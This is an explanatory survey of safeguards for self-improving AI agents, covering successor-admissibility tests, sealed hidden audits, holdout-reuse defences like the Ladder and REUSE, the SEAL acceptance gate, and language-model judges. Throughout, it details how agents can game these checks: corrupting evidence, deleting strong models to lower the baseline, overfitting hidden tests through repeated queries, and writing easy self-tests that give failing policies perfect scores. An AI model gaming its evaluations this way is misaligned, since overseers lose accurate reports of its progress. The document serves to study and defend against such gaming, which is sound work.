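Scoreₛ(Lift(M(s′))) ≥ BestScore(s) − κ(Stakes(s)).

Here s is the agent's present state and s′ is its state after the modification. The terms are as follows.

- M(s′) is the model that the successor would use.
- Lift translates that model into predictions about observations that the present agent can compare with its own.
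- Scoreₛ measures predictions against observations under a strictly proper scoring rule, with higher scores better.
- BestScore(s) is the best score of any model available to the agent now.
- κ is the tolerance, which shrinks as the stakes rise.

With log loss, the condition means that the successor's loss can exceed the lowest available loss by at most κ. If model A is the best available, with a loss of 0.60 bits a day, and κ is 0.05 bits, the successor's loss can be at most 0.65 bits a day. If the reservoir is nearly full and κ falls to 0.01, the limit is 0.61.

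The argument for the theorem is short. The project calls an agent reflectively closed, roughly, when its constraints also govern what it does to itself. Under a rule of the framework, such an agent endorses only epistemically admissible modifications, meaning those that satisfy the inequality. An agent that follows the rule therefore never endorses a successor that fails the test. Like the safety of Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents, this result is close to true by definition. The theorem specifies what a designer would have to build, but doesn't show that any trained system would meet the specification. *Explaining Axionic Alignment IV* (2025) describes the project's conditions as architectural constraints rather than moral injunctions.

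The theorem does avoid judging new models by old beliefs. The present scoring rule still applies, but it compares the successor's predictions with observations. The candidate that gave a 90% chance of rain could score better than the incumbent, whatever the incumbent had predicted.

The notes address Goodhart effects by allowing the score to include only the match between predictions and observations. This excludes compute use, speed, usefulness, elegance and the agent's own confidence, so an agent can't make a poor model look good by redefining what counts as a good model. Giving a table of past weather a one-bit name doesn't help either, because the score ignores the length of descriptions. But an agent can still improve a strictly proper score without changing its definition, by choosing easy test days or influencing the events it forecasts.

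Ignoring length also removes the usual penalty for memorization. If the score covers days the agent has already recorded, the agent can easily build a table of them. The table then counts as an available model and sets the best score, so it would pass the test and Model A would fail. The condition makes sense only if the scored days are new to every model in the comparison.

The notes require "capability closure" for the model class, which means that the available models include any that the agent could trivially construct, retrieve or reconstruct, whether or not it currently stores them. This is meant to stop an agent from deleting its good models and then excusing a bad one as the best available. It is a defence against one kind of baseline gaming, although the notes don't use that term. *Explaining Axionic Alignment IV* raises a similar worry about a separate baseline, which the project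 uses to measure avoidable harm. It leaves open whether an agent could game that baseline by describing its actions differently or changing the period it considers.

In the earlier example, deleting model A made model C (0.80 bits) look like an improvement on model B (0.90 bits). If the agent could restore model A from a backup or easily retrain it from the same records, model A still counts, so the limit stays at 0.65 bits and model C fails. If model A is permanently lost, the best available loss is 0.90 bits and model C passes. The test would have blocked the deletion only if it had treated the deletion as a modification, since it left the agent with model B.

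Capability closure also stops repeated small losses, as long as the agent can recover its old models. After a first step from 0.60 to 0.65 bits, a second step to 0.70 fails because model A is still the standard, as it would be under a best-ever baseline. But the inequality constrains only the model that the successor uses, not the models it keeps. A single modification could therefore adopt a model that loses 0.65 bits, destroy model A beyond recovery, and still pass. The best available loss would then be 0.65, and the drift described earlier could continue one tolerance at a time.

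According to the notes, the theorem blocks the deletion of high-performing models. The stated inequality blocks only deletions that leave the successor's model outside the tolerance. An agent that uses model A could delete a better, unused model that loses 0.57 bits, because A is within 0.05 of it. The deletion wouldn't directly benefit the agent, since the theorem sets a condition and doesn't reward low regret, but it would lower the standard for the next modification. A further requirement could prevent this, for example that the best model available after a modification be no worse than the best one available before it.

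Letting the tolerance depend on the stakes creates another loophole. Suppose the tolerance is 0.20 bits in the dry season and 0.01 when floods are likely. In the dry season, the agent may replace model A with model C and lose model A permanently. When the floods come, the strict tolerance applies to a standard of 0.80 bits, and the agent can no longer do better. To prevent this, the designers would have to set the tolerance by the highest stakes at which the agent might later use the model.

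Capability closure is also hard to apply. Nobody can list every model that a capable agent could construct, and the agent may be able to build one that uses air pressure years before it thinks of trying. If undiscovered models count, the incumbent may already fail the test, but nobody can calculate whether it does. If only known models count, the agent can keep the standard low by not looking for better ones. The word "trivially" implies a boundary somewhere between these extremes but doesn't specify it, so someone has to choose one.

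According to the notes, the theorem guarantees neither that the available models include a good one nor that the evidence is uncorrupted. Suppose the agent covers the rain gauge, so that every day's record is dry. A candidate that always gives a 1% chance of rain then loses about 0.01 bits a day and gets the best score. An honest forecaster that gives 85% on half of the days and 15% on the rest loses about 1.5 bits a day on the same record. An agent that obeyed the theorem could not endorse keeping the honest forecaster.

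## What does a fixed, hidden test guarantee?

An agent that covers the rain gauge can pass any test that relies on the gauge. One remedy is a sealed audit, a fixed test that the agent cannot choose, alter or inspect. Mittal and Gupta worked out how far an agent's total reward can exceed its real improvement when the reward comes from such a test. They started from compression progress, a much older idea for making artificial agents curious.

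### Compression progress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposed rewarding an agent for finding a shorter way to encode its past observations, with the reward equal to the number of bits saved. An agent that discovered Newton's law of gravity would get a large reward, because the formula greatly shortens the record of many falling objects. For a forecaster, the length of the encoded record is its total log loss, as in minimum description length (MDL), so it gets this reward by reducing that loss.

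Schmidhuber's first version, from 1990, rewarded prediction errors instead. He assumed that the agent would learn wherever its errors were large, but errors never shrink in front of a screen of white noise. In 1991 he switched to rewarding improvement in prediction. An agent with that reward stops seeking out the noise, which never becomes more predictable, and a dark room, which soon becomes perfectly predictable.

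Schmidhuber requires the old and new compressors to encode the same data, so the agent can't gain by switching to easier data between the two measurements. But the data are the agent's whole history so far, which its own actions affect. A rain forecaster that moves to the desert can earn rewards for learning the desert's weather while its forecasts for home get worse. Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help to predict the future. Mittal and Gupta avoid relying on this assumption by replacing the history with a sealed audit.

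### Why the rewards add up

Let L₀ be the agent's audit loss at the start and Lₜ its loss after t modifications. The reward for modification t is the fall in loss,

rₜ = Lₜ₋₁ − Lₜ,

which is negative if the modification makes the agent worse. The total is

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ = (L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + … + (Lₜ₋₁ − Lₜ) = L₀ − Lₜ.

In the sum of the rewards, every loss between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If a forecaster's audit loss goes from 0.90 bits a day to 0.70, then 0.75, then 0.60, its rewards are 0.20, −0.05 and 0.15. They add up to 0.30, the difference between 0.90 and 0.60. Because log loss can't fall below zero, the total can't exceed the initial loss, L₀, however long the agent runs.

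The proof holds only if the loss function stays the same and every deterioration is deducted in full. Mittal and Gupta tested what happens without the deductions by moving a model back and forth between a better and a worse state, the cycling trick described earlier. Rewards that ignored deteriorations added up to 1.42, while signed rewards, which deducted them, added up to −0.07, the model's actual change. The rewards without deductions overstated progress in all 20 runs.

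In another experiment, Mittal and Gupta kept the deductions but measured progress on the agent's own stream of training data. The rewards were between 29 and 30, while the real improvement on the sealed audit was 0.72 to 0.74. This is the fortyfold overstatement mentioned earlier. When they varied how biased the stream was, the overstatement was about as large at the lowest setting as at the middle one, so deliberately choosing easy data can't be the whole explanation. A model usually improves most on whatever it has just studied, which probably contributes. At the highest setting, performance on the audit got slightly worse.

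### The allowance for a finite test

So far, L has meant the average loss over everything that could appear in the audit, such as every possible day in a given climate. A real audit contains a limited number of items, and the agent's score is its average loss on those items, written L̂. Suppose that L̂ and L differ by at most Δ for every model the agent could reach. The largest such difference is called the uniform deviation. The test may overstate the initial loss by up to Δ and understate the final loss by up to Δ, so

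L̂₀ − L̂ₜ ≤ (L₀ + Δ) − (Lₜ − Δ) = (L₀ − Lₜ) + 2Δ.

The total reward therefore exceeds the true improvement by at most 2Δ. This bound doesn't grow with the number of modifications, because the errors in the intermediate scores cancel along with the scores.

Calculating a value for Δ requires a limit on the loss from a single item, and ordinary log loss has none. Mittal and Gupta therefore treat any probability below 1% as 1%, which caps the loss at −ln 0.01, or about 4.6 nats. (A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The cap slightly weakens the incentive for honesty. A forecaster that believes the chance of rain is 1% now does best by announcing 0%, because it loses the same 4.6 nats if it rains and slightly less if it doesn't.

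For one model, chosen before anyone draws the test items, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the test is wrong by more than ε to 2 exp(−2nε²/R²). Here n is the number of items and R is the range of the loss. With N models, the chance that the test is wrong about any of them is at most N times as large. Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

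Δ ≤ R √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n), with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose there are 1,000 models and 512 test items, the range is 4.6 nats, and the designers want 95% confidence. Then ln(2N/δ) = ln 40,000 ≈ 10.6, so Δ is about 0.47 and the allowance is about 0.94 nats, or 1.35 bits. This allowance is useless for the rain forecaster, because a perfect forecast beats a constant 50% forecast by only 1 bit. Reducing the allowance to 0.1 nats takes about 45,000 items, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items.

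The formula is pessimistic because it allows for the most erratic losses possible within the range. If the losses of all 1,000 models varied only as much from day to day as those of the 85-or-15 forecaster, a bell-curve approximation would give an allowance of about 0.32 bits instead of 1.35. Mittal and Gupta also call the formula's constant loose. When they measured tests of different sizes, the deviation shrank in proportion to n^−0.527, close to the predicted n^−0.5.

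Even a million models would raise the allowance only from 0.94 to 1.20 nats. But a small neural network with a million weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 16 million possible settings. If each setting counts as a model, keeping the allowance to 0.1 nats would take about 47 billion test items. With 512 items, the allowance would be hundreds of nats, far above the maximum possible loss of 4.6.

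A class this large may contain models that have memorized the test. Mittal and Gupta demonstrated the danger by training a model directly on an audit of 24 items. Its score improved by 2.39 nats on those items but worsened by 1.50 nats on fresh ones. The bound still holds in such a case, but only because Δ is so large that the bound rules out nothing. A useful guarantee needs either a much smaller class of models or some way to stop information about the test from reaching the agent.

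### The entropy floor

Signed progress also limits what an agent can earn from noise. If an event has true probability p and a forecaster announces q, the expected log loss splits into two parts:

L(q) = H(p) + D(p, q).

H(p), the entropy of the event, is the expected loss from announcing the true probability p. D(p, q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra expected loss from announcing q instead, and it is never negative. So no forecaster can have an expected loss below H(p), and the total reward from this event is at most L₀ − H(p).

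A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. An agent that starts out giving heads a 90% chance loses 1.74 bits per toss on average, so it can earn 0.74 bits by learning that the coin is fair. After that it earns nothing more, however long it watches. (The cap on the loss can push a forecaster's expected loss slightly below the entropy for very rare events, but not for a fair coin.)

Mittal and Gupta tested whether this makes a practical difference. They trained a model on puzzles that required transforming a coloured grid according to a hidden rule. A generator produced fresh examples from 24 families of learnable puzzles, and 8 further families contained only random noise. A scheduler chose the next family to train on, favouring those that had recently yielded the most reward while still trying the others. Mittal and Gupta varied only the reward, with 20 runs of 5,000 training steps for each reward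 and 512 audit items per family.

Three of the alternatives were curiosity rewards. One rewarded prediction error. Random network distillation (RND) rewards errors in imitating a fixed, random neural network, which are larger on unfamiliar inputs. The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) also rewards prediction errors, but measures them on features the system has learned. The comparisons included random selection of families, rotation through them, and an ideal scheduler that never trained on noise.

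| What guided the training | Accuracy on active grid cells | Share of training spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal scheduler | 0.391 | 0% |
| Signed progress on the audit | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| Uniform random choice | 0.376 | 25.0% |
| RND | 0.371 | 25.1% |
| Rotation | 0.371 | 25.0% |
| ICM | 0.347 | 17.9% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |

The reward for prediction error did worst, as expected. Signed progress did better than the other rewards, but it beat random choice by only about one percentage point. Even the ideal scheduler beat random choice by only 1.5 points, so there was little room for a larger lead. Signed progress avoided noise only slightly more than random choice did, and less than ICM. It also had an advantage over the curiosity rewards because its reward came from the same kind of audit that determined the final accuracy. The experiment shows that signed progress resists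 noise better than raw prediction error does, but gives only weak evidence that an agent rewarded for it learns much more than one that picks its lessons at random.

### Repeated queries

An agent can learn about a hidden test by submitting models and reading their scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed how to do this with random guesses. Suppose a hidden test covers 4,000 days, and the system reports the share of days on which a list of yes-or-no rain forecasts was right. The agent submits 1,000 random lists, and about half of them score slightly above 50% by luck. It keeps those lists and combines them by taking the majority forecast for each day. Their small advantages accumulate, so the combined list should be right on roughly 61% of the test days, although it is still right only half the time on other days.

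The false gain grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, this attack quickly raised scores on 4,000 hidden labels, while scores on 8,000 other labels stayed at chance.

Mittal and Gupta ran a similar attack on a 200-item audit under five methods of releasing scores. The attacker made 8,000 queries, adapting its models to the scores it received.

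| How the system released scores | Overstatement of progress (nats) | Runs in which it exceeded 2Δ = 1.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score from the same items every time | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
| Score from a fresh subsample each time | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| The Ladder | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| Rounded score | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| One score only | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

The earlier formula gives a threshold of 1.64 nats for 8,000 models and 200 items at 95% confidence. With exact scores, the attacker exceeded it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the formula assumes that all the models were fixed before the test items were drawn, and this attacker used earlier scores to design later models. Fresh subsamples kept the overstatement to 1.37 nats, which is below the threshold but still a lot of false progress. Larger audits also helped. With exact scores, the attack succeeded in every run with up to 800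 items and in none with 3,200 or more.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public machine-learning competitions. It keeps a record of the best score so far. If a new submission beats the record by more than a set margin η, the Ladder releases the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old record, so the contestant learns only that the submission did not clearly improve on it. If scores run from 0 to 1, there can be only about 1/η such improvements, so a short list of when they occurred and how large they were contains everything the contestant has learned about the test.

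With a suitable margin, the Ladder's record stays within an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best score, which depends on the number of submissions, k, only through its logarithm. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real photo-quality competition, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The rankings hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant, so the protection did the contestants little harm.

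The Ladder does not fit easily with signed rewards. Its record never gets worse, so an agent rewarded according to changes in the record would never be penalized. It could lower its loss from 0.60 to 0.45 bits and keep the reward after its loss returned to 0.60. Its total reward would equal the first loss minus the best loss, instead of the first minus the last. A system that uses the Ladder would therefore need to penalize deterioration separately, and those penalties would reveal more about the test.

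*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes another defence, called Thresholdout. It compares each model's average score on the training data with its average on the hidden data. If the two are close, for example within 0.01, Thresholdout returns the training score, which the agent could have calculated itself. If they are further apart, it returns the hidden score with some random noise added. It stops answering after it has given a fixed number of these noisy scores. It also adds noise to the threshold, so that no single hidden item has much influence on any answer.

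An honest agent can use Thresholdout for a very long time because it seldom uses any of the budget. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of hidden items, as long as the number of overfitted models grows more slowly than the square of the number of hidden items. An agent that overfits constantly would soon exhaust the budget and have no test left.

### What a yes or no reveals

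A system could withhold all scores and tell the agent only whether each candidate was accepted. These decisions still reveal some information about the test, but the designers can bound the damage. If the agent's models depend on the test only through a series of yes-or-no answers, each possible series leads to one final model. The designers can therefore use the number of possible series as N in the formula, even if the agent's model class is enormous.

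Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, applied this to AI agents that do machine-learning research. An agent could submit up to 50 models, and after each one it learned only whether that model had beaten the best so far. A run ended after seven improvements. There are about 14 million ways to place those improvements among the submissions, regardless of how many weights the models have. With 5,000 test items, and at 95% confidence for all seven improvements together, the final model's measured accuracy is then within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy, compared with 2.4 points for the first model.

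On eight tasks, ranging from census data to language modelling, the agents with one-bit feedback did as well on separate data as agents that saw exact scores, or slightly better. The agents with exact scores didn't noticeably overfit either. Bertran and colleagues had given them a neutral instruction to try a range of approaches. When they instead gave agents the test examples and told them to maximize the score at all costs, the test score was more than 10% better than the result on separate data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

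Bertran and colleagues detected this overfitting by asking a fresh agent with no access to the test to reproduce each model from a description of at most 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The agent failed to match the original model's test score at every one of those 38 checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64. A short description can specify a good training method, but it is too short to contain the answers to thousands of test items.

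Acceptance decisions in a self-modifying agent create the same problem. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier methods, including sealed audits, for ignoring what these decisions reveal. This criticism isn't quite fair to Mittal and Gupta's theorem, which allows any amount of adaptation as long as Δ covers every model the agent could reach. But nobody can directly calculate a useful Δ for a large neural network, so the criticism applies to most systems that would use the theorem.

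Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, shows the agent only the decisions to accept or reject, and divides an overall error budget among all possible histories. Suppose the agent proposes eight candidates per round. If the system has accepted three candidates by round 100, about 80 million histories are possible. With an overall error rate of 5%, REUSE allows each comparison an error probability of about 1 in 640 in round 1, which falls to about 4 in 10¹⁶ in round 100.

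This strict standard can be met because the evidence needed grows only with the square root of the logarithm. If the candidate and the incumbent get different results on 10% of 2,000 tasks, the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect rises from about 2.7 percentage points in round 1 to about 6.0 in round 100. The guarantee is that, with 95% probability, every candidate accepted in the entire run is truly better than the one it replaced.

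In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a small language model spent 200 rounds modifying a program that classified types of forest. The researchers judged each accepted change on 50,000 examples that the system never used. With 2,000 test items, accepting every candidate that beat the best score so far led to 75 false improvements in 30 runs, nearly one in five of the accepted changes. REUSE accepted about a quarter as many changes, and none of them was a false improvement.

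The programs nevertheless ended up almost equally good, improving by 7.04 percentage points under the simple rule and 7.02 under REUSE. The false improvements did little lasting damage, at least on this task and with a proposer that wasn't trying to exploit the test. A stricter rule that divided the error budget equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons also avoided false improvements, but gained only 2.35 points. REUSE did better partly because it uses more of its error budget early, when there are more large improvements to find.

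*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) offers one reason why ordinary reuse does less harm than theory allows.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* points out that models trained on the same benchmark tend to make similar predictions, so an adaptive search has less noise to exploit.

Reporting several scores instead of one weakens these defences. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies tests with several criteria, which users may weight as they like. A submission can then be the best so far under any of many weightings, so many more submissions can set a record and reveal something about the hidden test. For a fixed number of criteria, the number of test items needed grows with log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the number of items needed rises to the order of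 √k.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. When the system revealed only new records in the overall score, the attacker's model falsely came first in 49% of trials on average. This rose to 95% when the system revealed the score on each criterion for every model that no earlier model had beaten on all criteria. They leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem. An audit that reports a separate loss for each town or type of weather would be more exposed to it than one that reports a single average.

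The defences also depend on the system keeping one record for the whole search. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when contestants hold several accounts, the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An agent that can run copies of itself, each with its own record, would be in the same position as these contestants.

### Poor starting points and missing subjects

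Even a perfectly sealed audit with unlimited items measures improvement from wherever the agent started, so an agent can still earn credit by deliberately starting poorly, as the paper mill did with its inflated baseline. The agent doesn't need to hide any knowledge to do this. Suppose it forecasts 99% or 1% every day when the true probabilities are 85% or 15%. Its average loss is about 1.01 bits, and it can reduce this to 0.61 by moving its forecasts to 85% and 15%, without changing which outcome it considers more likely on any day.

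The starting model's loss, L₀, is constant once a run begins, so a poor starting model doesn't change which later modifications earn the most reward. A poor starting model does matter if the agent can influence its own starting point, or if someone treats the total reward as a measure of what the agent achieved. The designers can prevent both problems by choosing the starting model themselves and reporting its loss alongside the total reward.

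Moderating overconfident forecasts improves their log loss, but doesn't improve them by every measure. In one test, Mittal and Gupta rescaled a model's confidence, which changed its log loss but not its accuracy. Someone who only wants to know whether to take an umbrella might gain nothing from more moderate forecasts.

The audit may also omit something that matters. If it covers only the home town, the agent can earn rewards there while its forecasts for the coast get worse. Forecasts that the audit does cover can also get worse, because the audit score is an average. Suppose 5% of the test days are stormy, and a modification improves forecasts by 0.05 bits on ordinary days but worsens them by 0.50 bits on stormy ones. The average still improves by about 0.02 bits, so the agent earns a reward for a change that leaves the town less prepared for storms. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge in their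 ethics statement that their guarantee doesn't show that the audit captures everything a user cares about, or that an agent that satisfies it is safe.

Finally, hiding the test during the run doesn't help if the agent has already seen it. Bertran and colleagues note that a language model may have memorized parts of a public test during its original training, and limiting feedback later doesn't undo that. They found no sign of this in their own experiments, but they suggest using data collected after the model's training ended. For the rain forecaster, that means testing on days after its training data were gathered.

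## What happens when agents write their own tests?

Someone other than the agent has to write a sealed audit and keep it secret. Agents that rewrite their own code often write their own tests instead, partly because people can't rewrite a complete specification after every change. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies how well such tests track real performance, using language models that write and improve small programs that play Atari games.

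Each agent starts with a weak game-playing program, called a policy, and a set of tests for it. In each of ten rounds, the agent reads the code and the test results, then edits both the policy and the tests. The tests produce a self-score between 0 and 1, typically the share of tests that the policy passes. The researchers measure deployment performance separately by running the final policy for 30 complete games under conditions that the agent can't observe. For example, the game may sometimes repeat the previous action instead of taking the one the policy chose. The agent never learns the results.

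Without protection, every edit takes effect. Guo and colleagues ran seven models on five games, and all 35 model-game pairs ended with a self-score of at least 0.70. Yet 15 of the policies scored below the reference for random play. GPT-5.5's tests gave its policies a perfect 1.00 in all five games, although those policies scored 0 in Seaquest and −21 in Pong, the lowest possible score in that game.

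The count of 15 policies below random play makes the policies look slightly worse than they were. Six of the 15 are Pong policies that scored −21, and random play averages −20.7, so they are about as bad as random play. In the other four games, nine of 28 policies fell below the random reference.

A policy can get a self-score of 1.00 without being good, because the agent may have written easy tests. The self-score can still work as an acceptance rule if it falls whenever the policy gets worse. In one Breakout run by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share of tests passed stayed near 1.00 while the policy reached 17.6 points, dropped to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Guo and colleagues call this a failure to retain, in which the agent finds a useful policy but loses it through later edits, and its tests come to share the new policy's mistaken assumptions. In other runs the agent never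 found a useful policy, which they call a failure to discover.

### Rules for the agent's own tests

Guo and colleagues used Breakout to compare six ways of deciding which changes take effect. Random play scores 1.7 in the game, and a human player scores 30.5. The averages below cover six models, except under the own-test gate, where one model ran out of time.

| Condition | Restriction on changes | Average final score |
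|---|---|---|
| No protection | None | 9.1 |
| Stricter tests only | The agent may strengthen its tests but not weaken them | 7.3 |
| Trivial baseline | The candidate must beat a trivial policy in a check the agent writes | 6.1 |
| Own-test gate | The candidate must pass a gate based on the agent's tests, or the old policy and tests stay | 9.6 |
| SEAL | The candidate must not do clearly worse than the incumbent on a hidden outside audit | 21.5 |
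| SEAL with scores revealed | As above, but the agent sees the audit scores | 15.4 |

Requiring stricter tests did not help, and four of the six models ended with a lower average than without protection. The requirement stops an agent from visibly weakening its tests, but the agent can still add demanding tests for situations that rarely arise in deployment.

Four of the six models also did worse with the trivial baseline. A policy can lose most of its predecessor's abilities and still beat a trivial one, just as a poor rain forecaster can beat a constant 50% forecast. Results varied so much between runs that these two rules may have made no real difference, but there is no sign that they helped.

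The own-test gate can reject a candidate and restore the previous version. The five models that finished averaged 9.6 with the gate and 9.8 without protection.

### The sealed acceptance check

With SEAL (Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop), the agent can still use its own tests for debugging and for planning its next change, but those tests no longer decide which changes take effect. That decision depends on an audit that runs each policy on a fixed set of hidden games and averages the scores. The audit uses the game's own scoring, with no human or language-model judge. Its games are separate from the agent's tests and from the games that measure deployment performance.

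In each round, the system first checks that the candidate is valid. It then runs the audit on the incumbent, which scores b, and on the candidate, which scores c. It calculates a tolerance,

δ = max(δ_min, ρ|b|),

and accepts the candidate if c ≥ b − δ. Here ρ sets the tolerance as a share of the incumbent's score, and δ_min is the smallest tolerance allowed. If ρ were 10% and δ_min were 1 point, an incumbent with 20 points would lose its place only to candidates with at least 18. An incumbent with 5 points would give way to any candidate with at least 4. Because the incumbent changes with each acceptance, this tolerance permits the gradual drift described earlier.

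If the candidate fails, the system keeps the previous policy and tests. Either way, the agent learns only whether the system accepted the candidate.

SEAL has four design conditions, each of which blocks a different route to a bad update:

- The system fixes the audit's games and conditions, so the agent can't choose easy ones.
- The audit stays secret, so the agent can't fit its policy to particular games.
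- The agent receives only a yes or no, so the audit score doesn't become a new target.
- A rejected candidate never takes effect. An accurate measurement would not protect anything if the system installed the worse policy anyway.

Comparing SEAL with the version that reveals scores tests whether secrecy helps. SEAL did better for five of the six models and equally well for the sixth. But much of the difference in the averages comes from Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, which scored 35.1 under SEAL and 12.7 with the scores revealed. Without that model, the averages are 18.8 for SEAL and 15.9 with the scores revealed. Doubao's SEAL runs also differed from one another by as much as 52 points, so this experiment alone is weak evidence for secrecy. The attacks on repeatedly used tests described earlier are a better reason to withhold the scores.

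No acceptance rule can make an agent discover a good policy. When a Pong policy already has the lowest possible score, −21, no candidate can do worse, so SEAL accepts every valid change. Guo and colleagues tested four models on Pong with SEAL, and two finished at −21, as they had without it.

### How much does the outside audit add?

All six models averaged higher on Breakout with SEAL than with no protection. If SEAL made no difference, this would happen by chance in about one in 64 experiments. But each average comes from only three runs, and the runs varied widely. Gemini-3-Flash, which went from 7.9 to 30.0, is the only model whose reported ranges are enough to show that its worst run with SEAL beat its best run without protection.

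The number of proposed changes also varied between conditions in the main experiment, so some of SEAL's advantage could have come from extra search. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison on four models, giving each condition the same number of proposals.

| Average over four models | No protection | Own-test gate | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final Breakout score | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
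| Fall from the best score in the run | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Proposals rejected | 0 | 4 | 6.8 |

The agents found policies of similar quality under all three conditions, but the unprotected agents lost almost half of what they had found. Guo and colleagues reasonably conclude that SEAL helps by preventing good policies from being overwritten. However, the own-test gate provides about 80% of SEAL's gain, so most of the benefit in this comparison came from being able to reject a change and keep the old version, even when the agent used its own tests to decide.

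Results from other systems make this plausible. Hu and Tang found that after the first rewrite of a simple instruction, only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they would replace. When most proposals are harmful, even a rough filter can help a lot.

The remaining difference of 1.5 points is too small to settle whether an outside audit is better. SEAL was ahead for three models and slightly behind for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 16.2 points against 16.4. Guo and colleagues don't say how many runs this comparison used, and the unprotected DeepSeek result closely matches a single run they plot separately. However, the own-test gate brought no average improvement in the main experiment. Its value may depend on which tests the agent happens to write. In the smaller comparison, the gate rejected none of MiniMax-M2.7's proposals, whereas SEAL rejected eight.

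In three other games, SEAL raised the average score in nine of 12 comparisons, left it unchanged in two and slightly lowered it in one. Some gains were large, such as GPT-5.5's rise from 272 to 640 in SpaceInvaders, but others were unclear. The study gives GPT-5.5's MsPacman score without SEAL as 879 in one place and 779 in another. Its score with SEAL was 801, which is a small gain over 779 but a loss from 879.

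A longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash shows that the audit can favor a version that performs worse in deployment. SEAL accepted two early versions. The second raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, but its deployment performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL then rejected all 19 later candidates, whose audit scores were between 5.7 and 8.0, so it kept the worse of the two accepted versions for the rest of the run. That version's 13.8 in deployment was still slightly better than the unprotected run's final 12.2.

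The audit covers a limited number of games, so it can rank two policies incorrectly. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) warns of the same risk, which the statistical defences described earlier are meant to control. A stricter acceptance rule doesn't always help. With 16 test items, two stricter rules that Hu and Tang tried ended about 2 points below a rule that kept any higher-scoring rewrite, although the difference could be due to chance.

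### A limit on what the agent's evidence can show

Guo and colleagues also derive a limit for any gate that relies only on evidence the agent can see, such as its tests, logs and scores. Suppose a candidate is either sound or worse than the incumbent. Let P₊ be the probability distribution of the visible evidence when the candidate is sound, and P₋ the distribution when it is worse. The gate can make two errors. It rejects a sound candidate with probability α and accepts a worse one with probability β, so

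α = P₊(reject) and β = 1 − P₋(reject).

Adding them gives

α + β = 1 − [P₋(reject) − P₊(reject)] ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. Rejection is one such event, so the difference in brackets can't exceed TV. If a gate decides partly at random, the same bound holds on average.

Suppose 98% of sound candidates and 95% of worse ones pass the agent's tests, and the gate's decision depends only on whether a candidate passes. The total variation distance between the two groups' results is 0.03, so the share of sound candidates rejected and the share of worse ones accepted must add up to at least 0.97. Accepting every candidate that passes gives exactly this total (2% plus 95%). Making the gate stricter or more lenient trades one error for the other, but at least one error rate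 will be 48.5% or higher. If the agent writes tests that every candidate passes, the distance is zero and the gate does no better than chance.

Asking the agent to review the same results more carefully doesn't change this limit. The gate needs new evidence that separates sound candidates from worse ones. For example, an audit that rejects 10% of sound candidates and accepts 20% of worse ones has error rates that add up to 0.30.

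Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the bound doesn't prove an agent's own evidence is useless. In their comparison with equal numbers of proposals, the own-test gate preserved most of the agents' progress, so those tests probably carried information. The bound also applies to an outside audit that gives similar results for good and bad candidates.

### Language models as judges

Many tasks, unlike games, have no score, so some systems use a language model to decide whether a change is an improvement. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on school mathematics. The model answered each question several times, judged its answers without an answer key, and learned to prefer the kind it accepted. Zhou measured accuracy with an answer key that was not used in training. Two rounds of training made wrong answers more convincing, raising the share of all answers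 that the model accepted from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning at length. This matters because a judge can overrate only wrong answers. If a is the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of correct ones that it rejects, then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a.

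When the model's accuracy is 20%, the judge can overstate it by up to 80 percentage points, but when it is 84%, by at most 16. When Zhou let the model reason normally, starting from about 84% accuracy, the gap between judged and actual accuracy was about 9 points after training. An agent working near the limit of its abilities is therefore more exposed to inflated scores than one doing easy work.

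Neither a larger judge nor a panel of judges solved the problem. A judge with three and a half times as many parameters still accepted 77% of the wrong answers. When Zhou required judges from three model families to agree, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44% before. The judges tended to find the same answers plausible, so adding more judges provided little independent evidence.

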